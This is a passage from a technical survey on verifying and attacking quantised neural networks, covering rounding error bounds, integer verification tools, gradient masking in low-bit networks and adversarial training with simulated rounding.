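| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8, cut to 1/4 |
| 1 | 3/4, cut to 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4, cut to 1/2 |

At the input 3/16, score A is higher at every precision, so the network predicts class A. With a radius of 1/8, the adversary can raise score B to 5/16. Score A is 3/8 with three bits and 1/2 with one bit, so the network is robust at both precisions. With two bits, score A is 1/4 and the attack succeeds.

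The reverse also happens at the input 9/16, where the network predicts class B. With a radius of 1/4, the adversary can lower score B to 5/16, which is still above 1/4, so the two-bit network is robust while the other two are vulnerable. Attacks may also fail to transfer. For example, an input of 7/16 fools the one-bit network but not the three-bit one.

Real arithmetic gives the same score A as three bits. For both inputs, a verifier that assumes real arithmetic would therefore be right about the one-bit and three-bit networks and wrong about the two-bit network.

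### How often the conclusion changes

Giacobbe and colleagues also tested an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. They trained it in floating point and converted it to precisions from 6 to 10 bits, keeping the input pixels at 8 bits. The adversary could change every pixel by one grey level in 200 images and by two in another 100. Reluplex, a verifier for real arithmetic, checked the original network, and an exact method checked each integer version. For 244 of the 300 images, Reluplex finished its check and the exact method finished at every precision.

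| Bits | Natural accuracy | Robust in real arithmetic, vulnerable in integers | Vulnerable in real arithmetic, robust in integers | Median time of the exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% | 18 min |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

Reluplex certified 223 of the 244 images as robust. Seven of those certificates were false for the 8-bit network, and one was false for the 10-bit network.

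The 25% at 6 bits mostly reflects lost accuracy. The 6-bit network classified 73.4% of the images correctly and was robust on 69.7%, so at most about nine images were classified correctly but open to attack. The other false certificates, at least 52 of 61, were apparently for images that the network misclassified even without an adversary.

Attacks on the real-arithmetic network usually worked on the integer versions too, but 6% failed at 7 bits and 20% at 10 bits. Each percentage is based on about 20 images. Robustness also varied irregularly with precision, as in the small example. Some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10.

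Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *QVIP* a more regular pattern in networks trained with simulated rounding. More bits could make these networks much more robust, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed because it was similar at each precision. Training with simulated rounding may therefore reduce the irregularity left by simple conversion.

### Why accuracy can survive when a proof does not

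The worst rounding error in a neuron is far larger than the typical one. Suppose a neuron has 512 inputs, activations of about 0.5, and weights of about ±0.05. The activations use the same 8-bit grid as before, with a step of 6/255, and the weights use one from −0.5 to 0.5 with a step of 0.5/127. Rounding can therefore change an activation by up to 0.0118 and a weight by up to 0.0020.

1. The activation's error changes one product by up to 0.05 × 0.0118 = 0.00059.
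2. The weight's error changes it by up to 0.5 × 0.0020 = 0.00098.
3. Together they change it by up to 0.00157, and all 512 products by up to about 0.8.

This total requires all 512 errors to push in the same direction. Ordinarily they are about as often positive as negative, and mostly cancel. An error spread evenly over a rounding step has a standard deviation of the step divided by √12, which is 0.0068 for the activations and 0.0011 for the weights. The typical error of one product is then

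√( (0.05 × 0.0068)² + (0.5 × 0.0011)² ) ≈ 0.00066

The total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so the typical error of the sum is 0.00066 × √512, or about 0.015. With weights of mixed sign, the sum is typically 0.05 × 0.5 × √512, or about 0.57. The typical error is under 3% of this sum, while the worst-case error is larger than the sum.

The difference between worst-case and typical errors grows with depth. In the worst case, another layer of the same kind multiplies incoming errors by 512 × 0.05 = 25.6, so an error of 0.8 becomes about 20, more than the range of the activation grid. Typically, the layer multiplies errors by only 0.05 × √512 ≈ 1.13.

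Natural accuracy depends mainly on typical errors, and most images have margins large enough to absorb them. A proof, however, must rule out every harmful combination of errors, including ones that may never occur. Giacobbe and colleagues found a similar contrast in a network that predicted students' mathematics scores out of 100. Its average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points at every precision from 6 to 10 bits, but the largest difference they could prove possible between two students who differed only in gender was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits.

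A verifier can avoid much of this pessimism by analysing the integer network directly. About 0.5 of the 0.8 comes from rounding the weights, and those errors do not change after conversion. A verifier that uses the stored integer weights therefore needs no allowance for weight-rounding errors.

### Checking every bit

The exact method in the MNIST experiment uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers or other data has a solution. Here the variables are bit-vectors, which are whole numbers with a fixed number of bits, and the solver handles shifts, overflow and cut-off fractions exactly as hardware does. The formula combines three conditions:

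- Every input pixel stays within the radius.
- Every neuron has the value that the hardware would compute.
- Some wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

A solution to the formula is an adversarial example for the integer network. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the network is robust at that image. The method is sound and complete for the hardware it models, but it can take a very long time.

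Integer sums come out the same in any order, and Giacobbe and colleagues used this to speed up the solver. Hardware adds the products one after another, which produces a long chain of additions in the formula, so the researchers repeatedly split the sum into two equal halves instead. For the 6-bit network, this cut the median time from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. At higher precisions, the chain version never finished within the 16-hour limit. Of the four solvers they tried, only Boolector could handle even the 6-bit network. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, the method proved 99% of the tested images robust at 6 bits but timed out on every image at 7 bits or more.

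Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, made the formulas simpler. Their method first uses intervals to find the lowest and highest values that each neuron can take. It then makes three changes:

- It removes parts of the clamp that can never take effect. If a neuron's sum always stays between the two limits, the clamp disappears from the formula.
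- It gives each variable only as many bits as its range requires.
- It reuses multiplications. If the formula already contains 3x, for example, it obtains 6x by shifting the bits one place.

They tested a 6-bit MNIST network about the same size as Giacobbe and colleagues'. The table gives the share of images that each version could decide. The middle column shows the effect of replacing a component of Boolector with a newer one.

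| Radius in input steps | Earlier method | Earlier method, newer component | Simplified formulas, newer component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6% | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 55.7% |

Most of the remaining improvement came from simplifying the clamps. Without this change, the share of images decided across all four radii fell from 81.3% to 22.5%. Leaving out either of the other two changes lowered the share by less than one percentage point.

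### Is the integer problem harder in principle?

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. For problems in the class NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Finding an adversarial example is one such problem, since checking a candidate takes a single run of the network. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe that its hardest problems are much harder than any in NP. Verification in real arithmetic is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP but no harder, so the theorem seemed to explain why integer verifiers could handle only smaller networks.

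*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) showed that this explanation doesn't apply to the usual problem. The PSPACE result requires both that the property to be verified refer to individual bits and that the bit width be a separate input written as an ordinary number. A short description can then specify enormous numbers. For example, Henzinger and colleagues' proof uses values with 2ᵏ bits, where k comes from the logical problem they encode in the network.

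Verifying a network already quantised to 8 bits is NP-complete for either kind of property. Verification is also NP-complete when the bit width is given separately, if the property consists of linear inequalities. Robustness in an l∞ ball is such a property when the verifier checks one wrong class at a time. In theory, then, verifying an 8-bit network is no harder than verifying a real-arithmetic one.

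Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for integer networks are feasible with no increase in theoretical complexity. In practice, problems in the same complexity class can take very different amounts of time, and solvers still have to handle the many flat pieces of an 8-bit activation.

### Integer programming

An integer program is a problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Companies use these programs for planning and scheduling, so fast commercial solvers already exist. QVIP was the first tool to translate a whole quantised network into this form.

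The translation gives every neuron a variable for each possible output. Each variable is 0 or 1, and exactly one per neuron must be 1. Suppose a 6-bit neuron rounds (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16, with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 2. The result before rounding is 3.125, which lies between 2.5 and 3.5, so the inequalities set the variable for output 3 to 1 and the other 63 to 0. A radius of 4 around these inputs gives 6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 14 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 6, since the inputs cannot be negative.

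Each neuron needs only four constraints, but the number of variables doubles with every extra bit. On networks with up to 894 neurons, QVIP was still about a hundred times faster than Henzinger and colleagues' method.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, found a shorter translation. A single whole-number variable y represents the rounded output, and two inequalities keep it within half a step of the exact sum z:

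y − z ≤ 0.5

z − y < 0.5

The clamp needs a few more variables, but their number does not depend on the bit width. The EQV tool also models the scales and zero-points that PyTorch uses, whereas QVIP assumes a simpler grid whose steps are powers of two.

EQV combines the integer program with two faster checks. It searches for an attack using the straight-through gradient. It also computes bounds on every neuron, which may prove robustness immediately and otherwise make the integer program smaller. The table shows the results for 100 MNIST images with a limit of 30 minutes each. Where a network's counts in a row add up to less than 100, it misclassified the remaining images.

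| Radius in input steps | One layer of 100 neurons: robust / attacked / undecided | Two layers of 512 neurons: robust / attacked / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 / 2 / 0 | 88 / 1 / 11 |
| 8 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 16 / 2 / 82 |
| 12 | 62 / 28 / 8 | 1 / 7 / 92 |
| 16 | 33 / 57 / 8 | 0 / 22 / 78 |

If the input has 256 levels, a radius of 16 steps is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas research on certified training usually tests MNIST at 0.1 or 0.3. The larger network has about a thousand hidden neurons, while CNN7, the standard network for certified training on CIFAR-10, has about 230,000. However, training for tight bounds makes a network much easier to verify, and Huang and colleagues do not report doing this. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how well EQV would handle a certifiably trained network of the same size.

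The faster checks help at different radii. For a small convolutional network at radius 4, the integer program alone timed out after five minutes on 94 of 100 images. With the bounds added, it finished on all 100. At radius 16, the bounds did not help the network with one layer of 100 neurons, but the attack search cut timeouts from 60 to 15. Running the solver on 20 processor threads gave less than a 10% improvement.

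Huang and colleagues also compared four quantised networks with their real-valued originals. The originals resisted attack on more images at small radii, but the quantised networks seemed to do better at large radii. However, this comparison counts undecided images as robust, and the quantised networks had more of them, so part of their apparent advantage may come from searches that did not finish.

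Integer programming is not the only exact approach: Lechner and colleagues' branch and bound for integer networks can run on a graphics processor.

### Carrying a certificate across

Developers may be able to reuse the proof for the floating-point network if they can limit how far the two networks differ. Suppose a verifier has shown that the original's margin is at least m everywhere in the ball. If quantisation lowers the margin by at most g at any input in the ball, the integer network's margin is at least

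m − g

The certificate therefore still holds if m is greater than g. With m = 2.0 and g = 1.4, the integer margin is at least 0.6. With m = 1.0, the integer network might still be robust, but this argument cannot prove it. Verifiers often stop once they have shown that the margin is positive, so developers need to ask for the largest lower bound the verifier can find.

*Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization* (Murthy, Das and Islam, 2019), an early attempt to calculate such differences, treated quantisation as an arbitrary small change to the weights and used an SMT solver to find the largest effect on the output. The networks had one to four neurons and predicted the sex of cats or athletes from height and weight. Some of the reported maxima must be wrong. For one network, the maximum was 0.166 when each weight could change by 0.005, but only 0.0825 when it could change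 by 0.01, although the larger range includes every change in the smaller one. The method also ignores the rounding of activations.

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, account for both. They follow the set of possible values through each network as a zonotope, with error terms that the neurons share. At each activation in the quantised network, they enclose the staircase of rounding and clamping between two parallel lines. If the sum z runs from −4 to 4.3 steps, for example, the output lies within

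0.533z + 0.933 ± 1.2

These parallel lines are the narrowest pair that encloses the whole staircase. Handling rounding and clamping together also adds one error term per neuron instead of two. At the end, Debbas and colleagues subtract one network's zonotope from the other's to bound the difference in each score. A slower version of the method adds constraints that exclude impossible outputs, such as values below zero.

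They tested ten networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They compared against QEBVerif, a 2023 tool that tracks the difference between the two networks directly, run without its slower exact stage. The table gives the width of the error interval for a score around a single input, averaged across the ten networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits.

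| l∞ radius | Zonotopes | Zonotopes with constraints | QEBVerif, symbolic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13/256 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 26/256 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

If the error in each score lies between −0.7 and 0.7, the margin can fall by the width of that interval, 1.4. A moderately large margin could therefore preserve the certificate at the smallest radius, but the original network would need a margin in the hundreds at the largest.

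Most of that width comes from something other than quantisation error. At a radius of 19/256, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the 10-bit grid is 16 times finer. The width probably arises because each network adds its own error terms at its activations, and these cannot cancel in the subtraction. Making both networks share input variables gave almost the same average width. QEBVerif's bounds improved with more bits and were tighter than the zonotope bounds at the larger radii.

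QVIP had already objected to reusing proofs in this way because the available methods for comparing two networks were incomplete. Such methods can reject an integer network that is robust, and they cannot help when the original network is vulnerable but its quantised copy is robust.

Lipschitz networks avoid one source of loose bounds because their layers do not enlarge incoming errors, but rounding can still use up the margin. On the activation grid from the error budget, rounding 512 values can move the activation vector by up to 0.0118 × √512 = 0.27. Over ten layers, the error can reach 2.7, which lowers the margin by up to √2 × 2.7 = 3.8. An adversary with an l2 radius of 0.5 can lower it by only 0.7. With 12-bit activations, rounding would lower the margin by at most about 0.24. Rounded weight matrices are also no longer exactly orthogonal, so the developers would have to recalculate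 their Lipschitz constants.

Transferring a proof from the floating-point network is therefore most likely to work when the perturbation radius is small, the integer network uses more than 8 bits, and the certified margin is large. In other cases, developers will usually have to verify the integer network itself.

### Testing whether the two networks agree

When a proof is impractical, developers can at least estimate how often the two networks disagree. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks before and after a compiler has optimised their floating-point code. It draws random perturbations of an input, runs both versions, and counts how often the predicted classes differ. It stops when the evidence shows that the disagreement rate is below a chosen threshold (a pass) or clearly above it (a fail). If it reaches a sampling limit first, the check is inconclusive.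 With a threshold of 0.1%, 817 of 840 checks passed, 4 failed and 19 were inconclusive.

The method needs only the two predictions, so it could also compare a floating-point network with its integer copy. A small test can easily miss disagreements between them. If the networks disagree on 1% of perturbations, a test of 100 random samples will find no disagreement 37% of the time. A test with a fixed sample size needs about 4,600 random samples, all without a disagreement, to show with 99% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

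Agreement between the original and quantised networks on randomly perturbed inputs does not certify robustness, because an adversary looks for the rare perturbations that random sampling is likely to miss. The test is most useful for detecting conversion mistakes.

### A checking procedure

These methods can be combined so that the fastest checks come first:

1. Describe the integer network exactly, including its scales, zero-points and rounding rule, how it treats ties, and when it adds the bias. Run this description on a computer and compare its outputs with the device's on several thousand pictures. Any mismatch means that a verifier would analyse the wrong network.
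2. Convert the radius to the network's input grid by rounding the lowest and highest permitted value of each pixel. This gives the range of integers that the verifier must cover.
3. Measure natural accuracy on the integer network and count the predictions that changed. Certified training does not guarantee a good result here, since SABR networks can collapse at 8 bits.
4. Attack the integer network, starting with adversarial examples for the floating-point version. Count only examples that fool the integer network. A failed attack is weak evidence: in Giacobbe and colleagues' experiment, a gradient attack adapted to quantised networks found an attack for every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed four of the 33 at 7 bits.
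5. For images with a large certified margin in floating point, calculate a bound on the difference between the two networks. Check that the original certificate allows for floating-point rounding and that the bound covers the device's rounding rule.
6. Verify the remaining images directly on the integer network. Try interval bounds first, then integer programming or branch and bound with a time limit. Count undecided images as uncertified.
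7. Report certified accuracy for the integer network, adding the bit width and the rounding rule to the usual details of norm, radius, verifier and time limit.

Randomised smoothing does not need steps 5 and 6. The developers can repeat the vote with the integer network as the base classifier, using a method whose proof covers the rounding of the noise, such as Voráček and Hein's.

Any change to the scales, the rounding rule or the bit width produces a new network that needs new certificates. This includes moving from 8 bits to 10, because an image that is robust at the lower precision may be vulnerable at the higher one.

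## Adversarial training when the network rounds

Adversarial training uses the gradient with respect to the input to create attacks and the gradient with respect to the weights to train the network. In an integer network, both gradients are zero almost everywhere because rounding is flat between jumps. A gradient-based attack therefore never moves from its starting point, and a developer who only counts failed attacks will conclude that the network is robust.

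### One rounded neuron under attack

The integer neuron from the first section has inputs 0.30 and 1.20, weights 0.70 and 0.45, and bias 0.10. On the grid of sixteenths, its inputs become 5 and 19, and its output is 13, which represents 0.8125. Suppose the network predicts class A whenever this output is above 0.80, and the adversary may change each input by up to 0.05.

One successful attack lowers both inputs by the full 0.05, to 0.25 and 1.15, which round to 4 and 18. The sum is then 44 + 126 + 26 = 196, or 12.25 after rescaling. This rounds to 12, which represents an output of 0.75.

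PGD on the exact integer function usually misses it:

1. The random start moves the inputs to, say, 0.31 and 1.18, which still round to 5 and 19.
2. The slope of the output is zero for both inputs. The sign of zero is zero, so the step leaves the inputs where they are.
3. Every later step does the same.

PGD now amounts to a single random guess, and running a hundred steps instead of one doesn't help. Only the integer inputs 4 and 18 change the answer, and a random start lands on one of them about 2% of the time.

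Estimating the slope from nearby outputs is also unreliable. Changing the first input by 0.001 in each direction from 0.30 gives an estimate of zero. At 0.3437, close to a rounding boundary, the same method gives 0.0625/0.002, or about 31, although the slope in real arithmetic is 0.7.

If adversarial training used these exact gradients, its attacked images would just be copies with random noise.

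### What the straight-through gradient repairs

The straight-through gradient treats rounding as having a slope of 1. The neuron's output then has a slope of 11/16 for the first input and 7/16 for the second, so PGD lowers both. With a step size of 0.02, the first step moves the inputs from (0.31, 1.18) to (0.29, 1.16), which still round to 5 and 19. The second step moves them to (0.27, 1.15), which round to 4 and 18, and the attack succeeds.

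The first step moved in the right direction but left the output unchanged, because the straight-through gradient contains no information about where the jumps are. This can cause attacks that monitor their progress to adjust wrongly. Auto-PGD, for example, halves its step size when the loss rises too rarely, which makes each step even less likely to cross a jump.

The straight-through gradient can also have the wrong sign. Suppose one neuron rounds t to a whole number, another rounds 0.5t, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. As t rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the unrounded difference rises from 0.45 to 0.55, so the straight-through slope is 0.5, but the rounded difference falls from 1 − 0 = 1 to 1 − 1 = 0.

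Saturated neurons still give the attack no signal, even if a slightly larger change would bring them back into range.

### Apparent robustness at one to four bits

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) compared five attacks on networks trained with 1- to 4-bit weights. Some of the networks also had quantised activations. The first and last layers stayed in floating point.

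The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10. The one-step, several-step and SPSA attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 0.03. ZOO and the Carlini–Wagner attack have no fixed limit on the size of the change and search for a small l2 perturbation.

| Attack | float32 | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights and activations | 1-bit weights only |
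|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 12% | 66% | 19% | 18% | 11% |
| Several gradient steps | 7% | 66% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| ZOO | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% | 0% |
| SPSA | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 11% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

ZOO and SPSA both estimate slopes from the network's outputs. ZOO changes one pixel value at a time by a tiny amount, so the output usually either stays the same or jumps, as in the example neuron. SPSA changes all pixel values at once in random directions, which works better on an irregular function. At 2 and 4 bits, SPSA fooled the network on every image tested, so the network's high accuracy under ZOO did not mean it was robust.

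The fully binary network kept 16% accuracy under the SPSA attack, but its natural accuracy was only 79%, compared with 89% for the float32 network. Some of the 16% may reflect real robustness, but a stronger attack might remove it.

Bernhard and colleagues attribute the masking to activation rounding, since networks with only their weights quantised showed no comparable effect. However, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found masking in networks with 1-bit weights and floating-point activations. They had binarised every layer, including the last, and trace the masking to how signals pass through such networks. The masking disappeared in their ImageNet experiments, which kept the first and last layers in floating point and used extra scale factors to adjust each layer.

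### An attack adapted to binary networks

Part of the problem is that very large scores can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss zero. The slope of the loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. In a two-class network with a margin of 120, the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive float32 number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so both slopes round to exactly zero.

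Gupta and Ajanthan multiply all the scores by a positive number β before computing the loss. With β = 1/60, the margin in the example becomes 2, the wrong class has probability 0.12, and the slopes are −0.12 and 0.12. Multiplying by β doesn't change which score is highest, so any adversarial example for the rescaled network also fools the original.

A very small β would shrink the gradient again, so the attack must choose β carefully. One version calculates how strongly the scores respond to the input and sets β so that the average response is 1. It lowers β further if the probability of the correct class is still within 0.01 of 1. Another version searches for the β at which the gradient is most sensitive to changes in the input.

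The table shows adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 20 attack steps. The adapted attack is the first version.

| Network | Precision | PGD | Adapted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | float32 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | 1-bit weights | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | 1-bit weights | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | 1-bit weights and activations | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | 1-bit weights and activations | 78.01% | 0.01% |

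Giving ordinary PGD more computation did not reveal the weakness. With 20 random restarts, it still left the fully binary VGG-16 with 59.26% accuracy. Attacks designed to avoid gradient masking also missed part of the weakness. On the fully binary ResNet-18, Auto-PGD with the rescaled margin loss left 6.32% accuracy, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 21.45%. A gradient-free attack is therefore a useful check, but its failure is only weak evidence that a network is robust.

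### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Quantisation could in principle remove small perturbations. If 3-bit activations cover the range from 0 to 6, the levels are about 0.86 apart, and rounding usually removes a change of 0.1. But if that change pushes the value across a rounding boundary, it grows to about 0.86.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that, after the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, 3-bit rounding reduced the relative difference between original and attacked activations when the perturbation radius was small, but increased it above 3/255. Deeper layers amplified the difference, so a small perturbation in the image could cross many rounding boundaries in later layers. The effect was stronger with fewer bits.

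Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) · the sum over layers of ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here β is the strength of the penalty, not the score multiplier in the adapted attack. The penalty pushes each weight matrix towards orthogonality so that the layer does not enlarge differences between its inputs. The method gives no certificate, because training may not reach exact orthogonality and rounding can still turn a tiny difference into a full step.

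The table shows natural accuracy, then accuracy under a one-step attack at 8/255. Only the activations use the stated precision, and the attack uses the straight-through gradient.

| Activations | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 94.8 / 39.3 | 95.9 / 49.1 |
| 5 bits | 94.7 / 30.2 | 95.8 / 51.8 |
| 4 bits | 93.9 / 19.0 | 95.8 / 49.8 |
| 2 bits | 84.9 / 8.5 | 95.6 / 50.4 |
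| 1 bit | 42.0 / 9.0 | 95.8 / 51.3 |

Without the penalty, quantisation makes the network more vulnerable to single-step attacks, but the best quantised network trained with the penalty scores 2.7 points higher than its float32 counterpart. Most of the improvement over ordinary float32 training comes from the penalty, which adds 9.8 points before any quantisation.

Very little of this gain remains under PGD. At 8/255, the ordinary float32 network was 1% accurate, and a network with the penalty and 1-bit activations was 4% accurate. On PGD examples transferred from another network, the defended network was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 50% compared with 64%. The penalty makes quantised networks more accurate, but without adversarial training it does not make them robust at this radius.

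Bernhard and colleagues' 2-bit network resisted a one-step attack slightly better than its float32 counterpart, while the 2-bit network in *Defensive Quantization* did much worse. The networks and training methods differ, and neither result is strong evidence about stronger attacks, which reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to almost zero in both studies.

### Eight bits on real devices

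Most devices use 8 bits, where rounding is much finer. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) quantised the weights and activations of three small, already trained image networks for microcontrollers. On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy was 88.3% in float32 and 87.5% in 8-bit integers. Square Attack, with a maximum change of about 0.01 per pixel value, reduced accuracy to 6.1% in float32 and 82.3% in 8-bit integers.

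The 8-bit network appeared to be very robust, but adversarial examples made for the float32 network reduced its accuracy to 29.9%. The direct attack on the 8-bit network had missed weaknesses that were easy to reach from the float32 network. It missed them because, on average, 88% of the entries in the slope estimates were zero for the 8-bit network, compared with 70% for float32.

Costa and Pinto also argue that quantisation moves inputs farther from the decision boundary. In their tests, Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class, found perturbations with an average l2 size of 1.38 that fooled the 8-bit network, compared with 0.19 for the original. But the attack can miss smaller perturbations. The transferred Square Attack examples had an average l2 size of only about 0.65 and still fooled the 8-bit network on most images, so part of the apparent extra distance probably comes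 from Boundary Attack having more trouble with the rounded network.

Some attacks failed to transfer. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary, reduced the float32 network's accuracy to 6.6%, but the 8-bit network still classified 78.4% of the same examples correctly. The perturbations had an average l2 norm of only 0.08. An example that barely crosses the boundary can easily end up back on the correct side after rounding, so such attacks are a poor test of transfer.

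In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked an 8-bit network without access to the original network. They ran 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images through the 8-bit network, recorded its outputs, and trained a floating-point substitute to reproduce them. The substitute agreed with the 8-bit network on about 83% of predictions. PGD examples made on the substitute at 8/255 reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The same procedure reduced the float32 version's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%.

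They describe the attack as exploiting weaknesses specific to quantised hardware, because it beats several direct attacks on integer networks but not on float32 ones. The nearly equal accuracies suggest a simpler explanation, that the two networks share most of their weaknesses and rounding makes them harder for the direct attacks to find. The comparison with those attacks is also uneven, since Square Attack's l∞ version had only about a third of the radius.

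*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, using networks that read imagined movements from brain signals. Rehman and Shafique simulated 8-bit weights and activations and ran PGD through the straight-through gradient, with 20 steps, five restarts and a radius of 0.005 on the standardised signal.

| Network | Precision | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
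| EEGNet | float32 | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, converted after training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, quantisation-aware training | 57.45% | 22.52% |
| ShallowConvNet | float32 | 57.73% | 42.39% |
| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit, converted after training | 57.60% | 42.08% |

EEGNet's accuracy under attack was already below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among the task's four classes, which could hide a difference. The difference for ShallowConvNet, which is more informative, is only 0.3 points. Adversarial examples transferred from float32 were almost as effective as direct attacks, which is evidence against severe masking. Rehman and Shafique also ran the converted networks on a Jetson device, whose predictions matched the simulation for 95% to 98% of inputs. The device kept some operations in float32, so this does not validate a fully integer network.

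Attacks transferred well here but often poorly in Bernhard and colleagues' experiments, probably because the networks were produced differently. The 8-bit EEG networks were made from the float32 weights, and their gradients pointed in almost the same direction as those of the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 for EEGNet. Bernhard and colleagues trained a separate network at each precision and found similarities close to zero. Attacks on a published network are therefore likely to transfer to a converted copy of it.

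### Adversarial training with rounding included

Quantisation alone adds little or no robustness in these experiments, so an integer network still needs robust training. Developers can combine adversarial and quantisation-aware training by running PGD on the rounded network with straight-through gradients, then using the attacked images for the usual quantisation-aware update.

Gupta and Ajanthan trained ResNet-18 networks with 1-bit weights and floating-point activations against seven-step PGD. Depending on the quantisation method, their adversarial accuracy at 8/255 was 41.3% to 42.8% under ordinary PGD and 39.3% to 42.1% under the stronger adapted attack. An adversarially trained float32 network reached 48.7% and 47.2%, respectively. The quantised networks' adversarial accuracy was about five to eight percentage points lower, but they kept most of it under the adapted attack.

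Rounding the activations makes it more important to check the training attack. Lin, Gan and Han trained three ResNet-18 networks against PGD, two of them with 2-bit activations. They then attacked each network directly and with PGD examples from a separately trained network.

| Activations | Natural accuracy | Direct PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
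| 2-bit, with tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit, with ReLU capped at 6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The tanh network's apparent 20-point gain under direct PGD is suspect because transferred examples are more effective against it than direct ones, a clear sign of gradient masking. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the examples its attack finds, and making the gradients useless to the attack can do this as effectively as making the network robust. The capped ReLU network shows no such sign and is slightly less robust than the float32 network.

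The Lipschitz penalty looks more useful with adversarial training than alone. With 1-bit activations and the penalty, adversarial accuracy at 8/255 rose from 44% to 50%, and natural accuracy from 86.6% to 87.5%. Accuracy under transferred PGD also rose slightly. However, the direct attack took only ten steps of 1/255, too few to cross the full width of the ball, and Lin, Gan and Han did not test an attack that rescales the scores. Some of the six-point gain may therefore disappear under a stronger attack.

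### Which order to use

Training a robust floating-point network and converting it afterwards is simpler, but can fail badly at low precision. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, found that adversarially trained networks lost natural accuracy faster than ordinary ones as the number of weight bits fell. They separate the error in a layer into three parts:

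(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

When an adversary changes an input and the network rounds its weights, the change in the product of a weight and an input has three parts. The first comes from the adversary, the second from rounding the weight, and the third from both together. For example, if a weight of 0.70 is stored as 0.6875 and the adversary raises an input of 1.20 by 0.03, the three parts are 0.021, −0.015 and about −0.0004. Adversarial training in floating point prepares the network for the first part but not for the second, which is present even without an attack.

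Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, converted an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 3-bit weights, leaving its activations in floating point. Natural accuracy fell from 87.27% to 19.84%, and giving selected layers extra bits restored it to 83.66%. Accuracy under PGD fell from 86.1% to 19.2% and recovered to 83.3%. The PGD attacker knew the network's structure but not its weights, so these figures don't measure resistance to a direct attack.

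Converting a network to 8 or 16 bits after adversarial training does much less damage. Costa and Pinto did this and found that the larger distances to the decision boundary from adversarial training generally remained after conversion, though their measurements depend on how well the attacks work despite rounding.

At 8 bits, it is reasonable to convert a robust floating-point network and test it, then continue adversarial training with simulated rounding if the network has lost too much accuracy. At 4 bits or fewer, it is safer to include rounding from the start of training. The evidence for this advice comes from different networks, precisions and attacks, so it does not isolate the effect of when rounding is introduced.

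### Testing an integer network against attacks

The attack step in the earlier checking procedure needs several attacks, because each can fail on a rounded network for its own reasons:

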